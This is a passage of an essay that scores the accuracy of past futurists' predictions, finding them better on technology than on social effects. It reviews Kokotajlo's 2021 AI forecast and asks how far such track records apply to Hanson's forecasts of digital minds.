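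Vague wording is an equally serious problem. Arb left 14 of Asimov's 66 predictions out of Asimov's score because they were ambiguous or near misses. He would score 35% if they all counted as wrong and 56% if they all counted as right. Scorers disagree even more about Kurzweil. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy in an article that cited a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu scored the same list and got 7%. Karnofsky cites two other projects that assessed predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book. In one, about half of the predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true. In the other, false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

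### Aggregates, conduct and institutions

Keynes forecast income correctly but not working hours, and Bell was right about jobs but wrong about institutions. This suggests that forecasters predict totals and averages better than they predict how people will behave. Arb's data allow a related test, because the scorers separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting the predictions about what technology could do from Karnofsky's totals gives the figures for the other group. The table leaves out ambiguous cases.

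| Writer | Technology alone | Technology with economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did better on technology alone. A forum post, *Futurism's Track Record*, gives the same impression from a wider but less systematic search. It finds that past futurists were fairly accurate about what would become feasible but showed little ability to predict the long-term social consequences.

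Forecasts of aggregates are not always reliable, however. In Mullins's study, 41% of demographic forecasts succeeded, but only 18% of economic forecasts did, the lowest rate of any subject. Many of those economic forecasts were about aggregates such as national output. Keynes did better partly because he forecast a wide range, with the top twice as high as the bottom. Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002) reports that many major studies overestimated another aggregate, the amount of energy the United States would use in 2000, because they gave too little weight to surprises. One surprise was how much more efficiently people used energy after the oil embargo of the 1970s.

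Momentum explains the successes better. Most people who will be adults in twenty years have already been born, so population forecasters need to predict only part of the total. Computer prices had been falling steadily for years when Kahn and Wiener wrote. Energy use has less momentum because millions of people can change it within a few years by buying smaller cars. Laws and institutions can change faster still, sometimes because of a single election.

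### A recent forecast of AI

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, from August 2021, is much closer to Hanson's kind of forecast than a list of inventions is. Kokotajlo imagined the most plausible events of 2022, then continued one year at a time, so each year's story depended on the previous one. Collier (2026) reviewed the results in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

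He correctly predicted the main order in which the technology developed. Models that predicted text became chatbots, then learned to work through problems in writing before answering, and then became agents that use computers and direct other agents. His forecast that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026 was too low. He also foresaw US restrictions on chip sales to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

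Kokotajlo's largest error was about society. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to become so effective that rival political groups would retreat into separate versions of the internet. Collier points out that AI has affected public debate much less than many people feared. Kokotajlo now suspects that he projected the politics of 2021 too far into the future. Technology companies were then using moderation to influence debate, and he expected AI to make them better at it. Many later stopped or changed sides. He is still unsure how much covert influence there is, because the people behind it don't publish their results.

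He also expected manufacturers to build new chip factories faster than they did, and wrongly predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024. He correctly predicted that agents would arrive, but he thought companies would train them on games such as Diplomacy, when they actually used mathematics, programming and web research.

This is an impressive record for a forecast written before ChatGPT existed, and it counts against the view that detailed scenarios are worthless. But Kokotajlo reviewed his own work in conversation, without a scoring sheet, and he concedes that some predictions were not quantitative enough to judge. People remember this essay because so much of it came true, so a fair test would need other detailed scenarios from 2021, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

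### How far the record applies to digital minds

Kokotajlo forecast five years ahead and Kahn and Wiener forecast 33, but years are a poor measure of how hard a forecast is. World output doubled fewer than two times between 1967 and 2000, the period Kahn and Wiener covered. Hanson's em era lasts a year or two but includes 12 to 24 doublings, so his forecast covers far more economic change than Kahn and Wiener's.

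Every forecast scored here was also about a society of humans. Keynes misjudged what people would do with more money, even though he knew their habits well. Forecasters of digital minds also can't rely on the momentum that makes human populations easier to predict, because an em population could double in a month or shrink as fast as owners switched off the hardware.

The failed forecasts of Malthus and Marx don't count strongly against Hanson's. They were wrong partly because new workers were slow to raise and train, which helped keep wages up. Cheap copying of digital workers would remove that obstacle to low wages, but past forecasts can't show whether copying will ever be cheap enough.
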